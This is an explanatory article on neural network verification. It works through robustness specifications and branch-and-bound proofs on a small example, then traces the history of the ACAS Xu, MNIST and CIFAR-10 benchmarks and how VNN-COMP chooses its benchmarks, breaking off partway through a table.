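# Benchmarks and specifications in neural network verification research

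## What does a neural network verifier prove?

Neural network verification is the part of computer science that tries to prove mathematical statements about trained neural networks. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a precise condition on its behaviour, and tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in a given set or to find an input that breaks it. Interest in such proofs comes from uses in which a rare wrong output can have serious consequences, such as aircraft control, automated driving and medical diagnosis. Engineers normally judge a network by its accuracy on a sample of inputs held back from training, but even a very large sample covers only a tiny fraction of the inputs the network could receive. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the early methods, gives this as a basic reason for wanting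 proofs. The best-known evidence that this gap matters comes from image classifiers, where changes to an image too small for a person to notice can alter the answer of even the most accurate networks (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the July 2026 round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Much of the research behind these tools concerns one kind of condition, which requires a classifier to keep its label when a chosen input changes slightly. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a tool for writing and checking richer conditions, describes the field as concentrated on a restricted class of properties, of which this is the most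 notable. Whether this narrow focus matters depends on what a verifier's answer proves.

### Networks, specifications and verdicts

A neural network is a function f that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier outputs one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

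Take a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2 (think of the brightness of two pixels), and two classes, A and B. The score of A is ReLU(x1 + x2), and the score of B is 4·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.1. Subtracting B's score from A's gives the class margin:

m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 4·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.1

The network predicts A when the margin m is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the margin is 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the prediction is A.

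A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for all of them. Cordeiro and colleagues write this with a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output:

for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

Many kinds of requirement fit this form. For example, one specification for a network that advises pilots forbids "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here P is a set of ranges for distance, angles and speeds, and Q is a constraint on which advice the network gives.

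The specification that researchers study most is local robustness. It requires the predicted class to stay the same for every input within a fixed distance ε, the perturbation radius, of one given input x. In the version that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) use in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, it reads:

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ argmaxᵢ f(x′)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ f(x)ᵢ

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The allowed inputs form a box around x, called an ℓ∞ ball. For the small classifier at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, the box is the square in which x1 and x2 each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification requires m > 0 everywhere in it. For a photograph, each pixel may become brighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. One computational reason for the popularity of this distance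 measure, according to Liu and colleagues, is that it leads to linear constraints.

Some definitions require the network to predict the true label rather than just keep its original prediction, as in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). The two requirements are equivalent when the network classifies the given input correctly. Otherwise, a proof that the prediction stays the same shows that the network is wrong on every input the proof covers.

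In VNN-COMP, an instance is one network, one specification and one time limit. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a classifier for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with one image, one value of ε and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as the same classifier with 100 different images.

The competition's verdicts read backwards at first. A verifier searches for a counterexample, that is, an allowed input on which the output breaks the condition, and the specification files accordingly describe the counterexample and not the desired behaviour. The verdict sat (for "satisfiable") means that such an input exists and the property is false. Unsat means that none exists and the property holds. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define this exactly for the file format in which VNN-COMP specifications are written, a format that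 for years allowed a query to mention only one network: a query is satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For the small classifier at ε = 0.1, the query is whether any x1 and x2 satisfy

0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6, 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6 and m(x) ≤ 0.

With ten classes instead of two, the last condition becomes a list of nine alternatives, one for each class that could score higher than the predicted one.

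### Why trying inputs is not enough

At ε = 0.2, the corner (0.7, 0.3) of the allowed square is a counterexample. Its margin is 1 − 1.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, so the network predicts B. The verdict is sat, and anyone can check it by running the network once at that point.

A counterexample also exists at ε = 0.12, but random sampling will probably miss it. The inputs with a margin of zero or less form a small triangle in the corner at (0.62, 0.38), covering about 1/480 of the square. A hundred inputs drawn at random would all miss this triangle about four times out of five.

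Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so researchers use directed searches. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most favours a wrong answer. Gowal and colleagues ran 200 steps of this attack, with 10 random restarts, on an image of an eight with ε = 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same distance that the network classified as a two. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that every image within that distance is classified correctly, even when the attack is strong and the network is small.

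### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A proof has to cover all the allowed inputs at once. Bound propagation does this by starting from the limits on the inputs and computing guaranteed lower and upper limits on the values in each layer in turn. The simplest form uses plain intervals, which Gowal and colleagues describe by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The ReLU is then applied to each end of each interval.

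At ε = 0.1 both inputs of the small classifier have midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.1. It follows that x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x1 − x2 between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLUs the ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 and 0 to 0.2. The least favourable combination gives

m ≥ 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1

This lower bound is below zero, so it neither proves that the margin stays positive nor identifies an input where it doesn't. The calculation is inconclusive because it combines two situations that cannot occur together. Within the square, x1 + x2 equals 0.8 only at (0.4, 0.4), while x1 − x2 equals 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4).

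Branch and bound removes the trouble by splitting the problem into cases. The ReLU on x1 + x2 causes no difficulty, since its input is positive throughout the square and the unit simply passes it on. The ReLU on x1 − x2 is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign. So the verifier treats the two signs separately:

- Where x1 − x2 ≤ 0, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.1, which is at least 0.7.
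- Where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the margin is −3x1 + 5x2 − 0.1, which is smallest at (0.6, 0.4), where it equals −1.8 + 2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

The true minimum over the square is 0.1, so the property holds and the verdict is unsat. Once the sign is settled, the network is a single linear formula, which is easy to minimise over a box. The split alone would not have been enough, because running the intervals layer by layer again in the case x1 ≥ x2 would still give −0.1. For other radii, the same reasoning gives a smallest margin of 0.9 − 8ε. This margin reaches zero at ε = 0.1125, so the class is safe around (0.5, 0.5) at every smaller radius, and a counterexample exists from 0.1125 upwards.

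Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe the general procedure in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They first add the output condition to the network as extra layers, so that the verifier only has to determine whether the minimum of a single number is positive, as with the margin m. The verifier then computes a lower bound on that number for the current problem. If the bound is positive, the output condition holds for that problem. If the verifier finds an input that makes the number negative, that input is a counterexample and the verifier can stop. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part. It can split on the sign of a ReLU, as above, or on the range of an input. They report that input splitting works very well on small problems with few inputs but is often inadequate for larger networks, where unstable ReLUs offer many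 more places to split.

Current verifiers also use tighter bounds than intervals, commonly by enclosing an unstable ReLU between straight lines. If its input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then ReLU(z) never exceeds u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the two ends of its graph. For the small classifier this gives m ≥ −x1 + 3x2 − 4ε − 0.1, whose minimum over the square is again 0.9 − 8ε, so a verifier with this bound would settle the case ε = 0.1 without splitting. The bound is exact here only because the line touches the ReLU at the worst input. In larger networks a gap usually remains between the bound and the true minimum, and splitting narrows it. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation in this way. α,β-CROWN, which took first place at VNN-COMP 2026, does too.

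Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with N unstable ReLUs can require up to 2^N, which is more than a million for N = 20. Good bounds resolve most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and few computer scientists expect one because the problem is NP-hard.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it settles every instance it accepts, given enough time. For completeness, Liu and colleagues require that the verifier never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real.

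A verifier that used only intervals would be sound but not complete. Its lower bound on the small classifier's margin would be 0.9 − 10ε, so it could prove robustness only for radii below 0.09. For radii between 0.09 and 0.1125, the property is true but the verifier could not prove it.

| ε | Interval lower bound | True minimum of m | Correct verdict | Intervals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.26 | unsat | unsat |
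| 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.1 | unsat | unknown |
| 0.12 | −0.3 | −0.06 | sat | unknown |
| 0.20 | −1.1 | −0.7 | sat | unknown |

*Beta-CROWN* (2021), the paper behind part of α,β-CROWN, gives a short argument that branch and bound restores completeness. Once the verifier has split all N unstable ReLUs, at most 2^N cases remain, and each is a linear problem whose minimum it can compute exactly. The smallest of these minima is the answer to the original problem.

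The condition "given enough time" matters in that definition because verifiers routinely run under a timeout, which, as De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban point out, makes even a complete method incomplete in practice. On networks with roughly 230,000 ReLUs, they ran long series of robustness queries with a limit of 60 seconds each and found no counterexamples despite several hours of computation per image. An unanswered query is not evidence for or against the property. Soundness also has a caveat, since many verifiers analyze networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded ones.

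### What a verdict covers

An unsat verdict for the small classifier at ε = 0.1 rules out a change of class at every point of the square, including points that no tester would think to try. The proof holds only for this network, input set and output condition, so it no longer applies once retraining changes the weights. It also does not establish robustness around a neighbouring input. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies on the edge of the proven square, and the network assigns it to A with a margin of 0.6. But the network is not robust around that point at ε = 0.1, because the margin at (0.7, 0.4) is −0.2.

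A verifier's verdict can also be true but worthless. The definition of local robustness does not refer to the network's task, so a network that assigned class A to every input would be locally robust everywhere, at any radius. A verifier would prove this with almost no computation.

Users usually care about the set of inputs that the network will receive in operation. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so specifications commonly replace it with small regions around items in a dataset. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this practice "data as specification" and objects that it certifies only inputs near the reference inputs. The network is also part of a larger system. A driver-assistance system, for example, has to recognise pedestrians, and a statement about pixel values is at best one step towards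 a statement about pedestrians.

Researchers have worked extensively on making verifiers handle larger networks. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) accepts the value of that work but argues that the field has largely overlooked how to define meaningful specifications. A faster verifier does not help with this, because it proves a pointless condition by the same calculation as an important one, so whether the result matters depends on the specification.

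## How did ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 become the standard test problems?

Most of the specifications that researchers use to test their verifiers come from two sources. One is a 2017 paper about ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The other is a series of papers, starting at about the same time, in which research groups tested their own tools on small image classifiers.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

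Until 2017, verifiers that did not simplify the problem could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verifier that could handle networks with 300 neurons. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex allows a ReLU's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input and repairs the inconsistency during the search. It splits the problem into two cases only after five repairs to the same ReLU. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

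The ACAS Xu test networks were originally built to save memory. ACAS Xu gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft, and its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they worried was too large for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 small networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper, had also worked on this compression, so the Reluplex group knew what the networks were supposed to do.

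Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which it appears, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the option with the lowest score is the advice. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

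Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for them. Property 3 is the rule about an approaching aircraft mentioned earlier. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

This property applies when the intruder is roughly 500 metres away, within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards one's own aircraft, with both aircraft travelling at more than 290 metres per second. Forbidding "clear of conflict" here is sensible, but it is a weak requirement because the two aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second. Katz and colleagues left for future work the separate question of whether following the networks' advice actually avoids collisions.

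Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove property 3 on all 42 networks they tried, in about eleven minutes per network. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large and covers every angle and all distances up to 60,760 feet. If the top speed is 1,200 feet per second, as in property 7, the input region of property 3 has about one forty-millionth the volume of property 7's. Volume alone doesn't determine the difficulty, which Katz and colleagues also attribute to the particular network.

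Two of the ten properties were false. Property 8 concerns a large vertical separation after weak-left advice. Its counterexample exposed a discrepancy between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks, but the group decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Even specifications written by people who knew the application needed revision after verification.

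The original study ran 171 checks: 45 for property 1, 36 for property 2, 42 each for properties 3 and 4, and one for each of the other six. The competition's version has 186 instances (4 × 45 + 6). Ladner and colleagues explain that it follows later work by the original group in applying properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) gives the same count, so the set has not changed in five years.

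Six of the 15 additional instances apply properties 3 and 4, which both forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, to three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks are for cases in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. Katz and colleagues don't explain the omission in their 2017 paper, but "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice in those cases. The six instances still test a verifier, but the networks' designers aren't known to have wanted the behavior they specify.

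ACAS Xu was also a convenient size. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries on two of the networks to five general-purpose solvers, with a four-hour limit per query. The best of them solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Developers of new verifiers now had a set of problems that were too hard for older methods but mostly solvable by one published tool, with running times to beat.

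### The image classifiers

The same paper contains an early version of the other standard test. Katz and colleagues took one ACAS Xu network, five arbitrary input points and five radii, and tested whether the network's advice stayed the same within each radius. This kind of query requires no knowledge of aircraft and can be applied directly to any classifier.

Other groups mostly chose classifiers for two public image collections. The digits in MNIST have 28 by 28 grey pixels, which gives a network 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, which gives 3,072. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, a paper on a program that translates verification problems from one tool's format to another's, collected the benchmarks that developers had used to evaluate 13 verifiers. They found 19 families, of which 14 use MNIST or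 CIFAR-10:

| Verifier whose developers used the family | MNIST: properties / networks | CIFAR-10: properties / networks |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 10,000 / 5 | 10,000 / 2 |
| DeepZono | 1,700 / 10 | 1,700 / 5 |
| DeepPoly | 1,500 / 8 | 800 / 5 |
| RefineZono | 800 / 8 | 200 / 2 |
| RefinePoly | 600 / 6 | 300 / 3 |
| Neurify | 500 / 4 | – |
| BaB | 12 / 17 | – |
| Planet | 7 / 1 | – |
| VeriNet | – | 250 / 1 |

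The other five families are ACAS Xu, with 10 properties and 45 networks; 500 properties of one network that predicts whether two simulated vehicles will collide; 500 properties of three detectors of Android malware; 200 properties of one network for automated driving; and one property of 81 artificial networks that always output the same value. The vehicle-collision and malware families also consist of local robustness queries.

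The number of properties is a poor guide to their variety. The 10,000 MIPVerify properties for MNIST apply the same requirement to each image in the standard test set. The smallest image families are more varied. Four of the seven Planet properties limit the network's output values directly, and the BaB family concerns whether a digit is odd or even.

Shriver and colleagues also found that developers had often built the properties into the verifiers themselves. The Reluplex group wrote a custom version of its program for each ACAS Xu property, and Neurify's developers hard-coded their properties too. Of 223 pairings of a verifier with a benchmark it could in principle handle, only 68 (30%) worked without extra programming, compared with 166 (74%) when the translation program was used.

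This obstacle affected some benchmarks more than others. Several groups converted ACAS Xu into their own formats, but nobody converted the driving network, although Shriver and colleagues considered it a potentially great benchmark and its 200 properties covered changes in brightness and contrast as well as independent changes to pixels. The driving network's size may also have deterred researchers, since it had 10,276 neurons, more than thirty times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

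### Why robustness queries were convenient

Someone writing a specification for ACAS Xu has to know which advice is right in which situation. For an image classifier, the labels in the dataset already give the right answers. Shriver and colleagues print a complete robustness specification for a classifier of clothing images in about twenty lines of code, including the lines that download the data. The user only has to choose an image number and a value of ε.

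Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, show how little work it takes to create a set of such queries. For each of three MNIST networks, they picked 100 random training images, paired each with a random wrong label and a radius from a short list, and asked whether any image within that radius received that label. The networks had 100 to 400 hidden neurons, few enough for an ordinary computer to train them in minutes. They note that smaller, shallower networks might be enough to recognise digits and would be easier to verify, but they chose deeper ones to stress-test their method.

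Developers can make a set of queries harder or easier by changing the radius, without writing a new specification. At one of the five points that Katz and colleagues tested, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Wu and colleagues openly adjusted the difficulty this way for a second group of networks, which estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. They set the radii so that the queries would include both sat and unsat cases, with more unsat cases, which people in verification find more interesting. This is a reasonable way to design a test of verifiers, but a radius chosen for that purpose doesn't indicate how much camera noise the aircraft has to tolerate.

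After a few groups released networks, later groups had another reason to use them, because a new method is easiest to judge on problems with published results. For a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) assembled 79 image classifiers from public repositories to compare eight verifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. The dissertation lists ERAN, the toolkit that contains DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono and RefinePoly, as the source of 60 of them. Much of the variety in the published record therefore comes from the choices of one group of developers.

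According to König's dissertation, researchers typically evaluate a verifier on a few benchmarks that they often created solely to test that method, and they often leave unclear how they chose the competing tools. As a result, researchers have claimed that several different methods are the state of the art without comparing them directly. In work on local robustness, a benchmark is most often an MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifier. This is an expert's reading of the literature rather than a count, but it agrees with the table above.

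König's own study shows how hard it is to leave this pattern. It is far larger than usual, with 100 images per network and about 16 years of processor time, yet it covers only local robustness on the same two datasets. König's reasons are practical, since many such networks are public and many verifiers support the task without modification. To make the networks representative, he takes them from earlier verification papers, so they represent what verification researchers use. The main radius, 0.012, is also in the middle of the values used in earlier studies. König argues that the findings apply more widely because most verification tasks can be translated into robustness queries. A richer specification can be translated this way once someone has written it, but that doesn't show that a verifier that is fast on digit images will also be fast on the translated problem.

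### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use these datasets, even to study new questions. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for its behaviour on a task. They use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a region of inputs, whereas earlier methods checked only samples. They run their experiments on what they call standard benchmarks of the verification literature: MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and the taxiway task. The familiar networks have a clear advantage here because an existing verifier could handle them.

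Papers on faster search often reuse the same networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) tests its method on two MNIST networks with 512 and 1,024 ReLUs and three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs, and describes the datasets as standard benchmarks. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same five networks for its 500 problems. This makes the two methods easier to compare, but it also means the second paper adds no evidence about other kinds of network.

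ACAS Xu has lasted equally well. *MUC-G4* (2025), on verifying compressed networks, uses it with MNIST. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), on properties that compare two runs of a network, uses it with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses it with newer benchmarks from robot navigation, control and language processing. Its stated reasons for the selection are relevance to safety, diversity and established use. Tractability is also an explicit criterion, as the paper includes every competition benchmark to which its proof-producing verifier reasonably scales.

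The original meaning of a property can get lost after nine years of reuse. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses property 2 to compare tools that bound the probability of an unsafe output. It says the property requires that "clear of conflict" is not the best action. Katz and colleagues had required that it is not the worst action when an intruder is far away and much slower. Taken literally, the new wording treats "clear of conflict" as unsafe in that situation, even though it is the natural advice. The mistake may be only in the description, and the comparison is still fair as long as every tool checked the same requirement. But an engineer who wanted to use these networks in an aircraft would need to know which requirement that was.

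## Who chooses the competition's benchmarks, and what have they chosen?

Before VNN-COMP, each research group chose the problems on which it tested its verifier. The competition has made this a joint choice, but most of the people choosing are still tool builders. Competing teams proposed at least 13 of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main ranking, and since 2024 they have also voted on which benchmarks the main ranking includes.

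### How a benchmark enters the competition

The calendar has hardly changed since 2022. The organisers invite teams in February and settle the rules by April or May. People propose benchmarks and discuss them in a public GitHub thread until June. The teams submit their tools by mid-July, and the organisers run them and present the results later that month.

A proposal consists of networks, specifications and a time limit for each instance. Proposers have included competing teams, companies and university groups without a verifier of their own. Some also supply a script that generates new instances from a random seed. Collins Aerospace does this for its networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report that the teams chose their tools' parameters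 before the final test sets became public. A team can therefore prepare for a particular network and type of specification, but not always for the exact inputs.

The present voting rule dates from 2024, when the competition first divided its benchmarks into two tracks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool participants vote for it. If it gets at least one vote but fewer than half, it enters the extended track, which is ranked separately. A benchmark with no votes would not count, but every benchmark proposed in 2024, 2025 and 2026 received at least one. The regular track has mattered more in practice, because the places that the 2025 and 2026 reports list for each tool come from it.

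The published rule could mean one vote per team or one per tool, which makes the threshold slightly ambiguous. Ladner and colleagues write that eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, but they list thirteen tools, probably because Vanderbilt University and Stony Brook University entered two each. Half, rounded up, would be six votes if teams vote and seven if each tool gets a vote.

### Seven editions

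The 2020 edition already included a set of robustness problems from the OVAL team, and several later papers reused versions of this set. In 2021 the competition began using common file formats, with ONNX, a general format for storing neural networks, for the networks and VNN-LIB for the specifications. These addressed the incompatibility between tools and benchmarks that Shriver and colleagues had measured. In 2022 the organisers added a common format for counterexamples.

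In 2022, as in 2021, the organizers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon servers. Teams could choose from five types of machine in 2022. Four cost about three dollars an hour, and the fifth was much weaker. Since 2023 there have been three types, all at equal cost, so a team can choose either many processors or a graphics card without getting a larger budget than its competitors.

| Year | Teams that submitted tools | Benchmarks | Tracks |
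|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 12 scored | one |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 scored, 4 unscored | one |
| 2024 | 8 | 20 scored | 12 regular, 8 extended |
| 2025 | 8, of which one withdrew | 25 scored | 16 regular, 9 extended |
| 2026 | 11, with 13 tools | 30 scored | 24 regular, 6 extended |

The 2023 figures come from *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023), and the 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 benchmarks contain 3,618 instances, with 3,373 in the regular track and 245 in the extended track.

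Two tables in the 2026 report divide the benchmarks into tracks differently. The overview table repeats the 2025 division, while the statistics table gives the numbers above. The scores confirm the statistics table, because a tool can earn at most 100 points per benchmark and the winner earned 2,344 points in the regular track, which would be impossible with only 16 benchmarks.

Most of the competition's scored benchmarks changed between 2022 and 2023. Only four of the 12 scored in 2022 were among the ten scored in 2023: NN4Sys (networks for databases and video streaming), the Collins Aerospace networks, a large image classifier called VGGNet16, and TLL Verify Bench, a set of randomly generated networks with a special structure. ACAS Xu, which was not scored in 2022, returned in 2023.

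Since then the collection has only grown. The 2024 competition included all ten benchmarks scored in 2023, the 2025 competition all 20 from 2024, and the 2026 competition all 25 from 2025, although their proposers revised some of them. In 2026 seven benchmarks moved up from the extended to the regular track, and none moved down. Keeping old benchmarks makes results easier to compare across years, and it also means that a proposal from 2023 can still affect the 2026 ranking without having to displace a newer one.

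### What the six-hour limit does

The time limits of all instances in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, or 21,600 seconds. Within this budget, the proposer has to choose between many instances with little time each and a few instances with more. The 2026 benchmarks differ widely in this respect:

| Benchmark | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
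| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | about 30 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classifiers) | 60 | 6 minutes |
| VGGNet16 (a large image classifier) | 18 | 20 minutes |

Proposers often use the full six hours allowed for a benchmark. In 2022 the OVAL team submitted 30 instances of 720 seconds each, which is exactly six hours. Another 2022 benchmark, on large image classifiers, has 98 instances with four different time limits, and the total is also six hours. The 1,080 specifications in safeNLP were drawn at random because of the time constraint.

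No benchmark can therefore come close to covering a normal test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a benchmark that included all of them could allow only about two seconds per image. Benchmarks with large networks have even fewer instances, because each instance needs more time.

The time limit also means that a verifier can fail on a property it would solve if given longer. Some of the original ACAS Xu runs took days. In the competition, a tool that needs ten minutes for one of these properties gets no points for it, even though an engineer checking an aircraft component could easily wait that long. Challenging Certified Training includes 18 instances chosen because α,β-CROWN had not solved them in 1,000 seconds, but the benchmark's average time limit in the competition is about a third of that.

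There is also a case for short time limits. The team behind CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, argues that waiting several days for a single instance is often hard to justify, and it chose short limits for its benchmark to encourage faster methods. Longer limits also cost more. The limits of all 30 benchmarks in 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, so running one tool for all of that time would cost about $440 at the 2022 price. Ladner and colleagues describe the cost of running so many tools on so many benchmarks as high, and they have published their evaluation software so that teams can test on their own servers.

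The organisers don't seem to enforce the limit strictly. The 2026 statistics list a budget of 15 hours for LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering an aircraft on a taxiway, and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf, which concerns power grids, though the printed rule makes no exception for either.

### What the benchmarks require

The competition's reports group benchmarks by the architecture of the network, so they don't directly show which kinds of specification the participants have chosen. The tally below is this reference's own. It puts each benchmark into the first of these classes that fits:

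- **Synthetic:** someone constructed the problem to test verifiers, for example by encoding a logic puzzle as a network, planting counterexamples or altering a network to make proofs harder.
- **Pixel robustness:** the answer for a test image has to survive small, independent changes to its pixels.
- **Semantic:** the answer for an image or sentence has to survive a change with a meaning, such as a camera movement or a rewording.
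- **Whole-domain:** the condition has to hold for every state in the network's operating range.
- **Application rule:** the output has to respect a bound, an ordering or a prohibition that follows from the network's task.

| Type of specification | 2022: benchmarks | 2023: benchmarks | 2026 regular track: benchmarks | 2026 regular track: instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel robustness | 6 | 3 | 8 | 975 (29%) |
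| Semantic | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1,252 (37%) |
| Whole-domain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 (0.4%) |
| Application rule | 2 | 5 | 7 | 672 (20%) |
| Synthetic | 1 | 1 | 4 | 312 (9%) |
| Not sorted | 2 | 0 | 1 | 150 (4%) |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 24 | 3,373 |

The eight benchmarks on pixel robustness in 2026 are CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, CORA, VGGNet16, ViT, Yolo, Challenging Certified Training and one on traffic signs. The semantic benchmarks are safeNLP, MetaRoom (camera movement) and one on distorted MNIST digits. Seven benchmarks contain application rules: ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, ml4acopf, LinearizeNN, the Collins Aerospace networks, cGAN (which generates images of a vehicle at a requested distance) and LSNC-ReLU (the stability of a small drone). The synthetic benchmarks are SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, ReLUSplitter and TLL Verify Bench. The only whole-domain benchmark is cersyve, which covers safety certificates for control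 systems.

Three benchmarks remain unsorted because their listed applications don't show what type of specification they use. Two, from 2022, concern reinforcement learning and probability density estimation. The third is MalBeWare, a 2026 malware classification benchmark that Ladner and colleagues don't describe. They also hadn't yet received descriptions of the six extended benchmarks, which are not in the tally.

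Some of the other classifications are debatable. The Collins Aerospace benchmark combines rules about the output with local robustness around recorded sensor data. ReLUSplitter takes older instances, including some from ACAS Xu and MNIST, and changes the network while keeping the specification. Yolo involves detecting objects rather than assigning one label to an image. Moving any one of these to another class would change two of the counts by one, but wouldn't change the overall pattern.

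Pixel robustness accounted for half of the competition's benchmarks in 2022 and a third of those in the regular track in 2026. The criticism that the field studies only one kind of condition is therefore too strong for the recent competition. It was already doubtful in 2023, when half of the scored benchmarks had application rules.

The semantic class is the largest by instance count because safeNLP supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track. Without safeNLP, 43% of the remaining 2,293 instances concern pixel robustness and 7.5% are semantic. The number of benchmarks matters more for the ranking, since every benchmark has the same weight however many instances it has.

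All the pixel robustness and semantic benchmarks in the table use specifications that describe a region around a particular image or sentence from a dataset. Together they contain 2,227 instances, or 66% of the regular track. The competition has thus moved further from independent pixel changes than from building specifications around data. Whole-domain specifications remain rare, at 12 instances, though this count understates their coverage because each one concerns an entire state space.

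### Teams that propose and vote on their own tests

α,β-CROWN has won every edition from 2022 to 2026. Its developers, a group of researchers led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in recent years, are also the most frequent proposers of benchmarks. In 2023 they were behind two of the ten that counted. Both the 2025 and the 2026 reports name them as proposers of seven:

| Benchmark | Subject | Track in 2025 | Track in 2026 | Instances in 2026 |
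|---|---|---|---|---|
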